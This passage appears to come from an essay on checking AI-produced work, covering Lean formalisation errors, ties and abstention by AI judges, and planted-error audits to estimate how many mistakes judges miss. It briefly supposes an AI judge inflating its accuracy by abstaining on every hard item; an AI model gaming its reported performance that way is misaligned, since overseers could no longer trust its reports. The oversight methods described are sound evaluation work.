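A mismatch between a theorem and its Lean version is more serious than one between two proofs of the same theorem. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone might try to state the false claim that a − b is never negative for integers a and b. If they accidentally declare a and b as natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof, because the statement is now true. Every step of that proof is correct, but it proves a different claim from the one they meant to test.

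Such mistakes are common even among specialists. The same paper that reports the 11 faulty translations from the *Annals of Mathematics* also reports that contributors had corrected 511 wrong translations in a repository of 3,604 formal statements. In the Ramanujan Challenge, reviewers evaluated four Lean submissions for one open conjecture. One was a complete proof, one proved only partial results, and two had major issues and did not formalise the theorem.

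So a person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but that can take much less work than reading the whole proof. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a project on Brownian motion, a model of random movement, whose main theorem depends on a network of 227 items. A tool selected 14 of them for a person to compare with the intended mathematics.

This makes expert time go further, but only where a formal statement is possible. Lean can check a proof, but no comparable program can check whether a legal argument is convincing or a treatment plan suits a patient.

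### Reporting uncertainty

Where no such check exists, judges can at least report when they don't know. If two experts can't tell which report is better but have to choose one, their guesses are recorded as preferences. Allowing ties would let them record that they couldn't tell. Researchers should also publish how often each judge called a tie, since the rules for counting ties can change an agreement rate by more than 20 points.

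Judges could also abstain from verdicts on single pieces of work. First Proof's negative scores encouraged the systems that wrote proofs to do the same. Suppose an AI judge is right on 90% of 60 easy items and 55% of 40 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 76%. If it abstains on the hard items, its accuracy on the rest is 90%, and experts know which 40 to focus on. Its developer should report both its accuracy and the share of items it judged, because a judge could otherwise look excellent by abstaining on everything difficult. The judge also has to recognise that an item is hard, which it may not do when an error is subtle.

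A developer could estimate how many errors its judges miss by planting known errors in a small share of the work they check every week, without telling them which items contain the errors. If a judge finds 40 of 50 planted errors, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67–89%. If it also finds 24 errors that were not planted, and catches these at the same rate, the work contained about 30 of them and the judge missed about six.

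That estimate is only as good as the planted errors. If the judge really catches half of the natural errors, it missed 24. *K2-Horizon* (2026) warns that planting can produce errors that would not occur in practice, so a developer should also use real mistakes from earlier work, including omissions. The developer would need new errors regularly and should keep them out of training, because a judge that has learned to find familiar errors may still miss others. Giving experts and AI judges the same planted errors would also show how many both miss.
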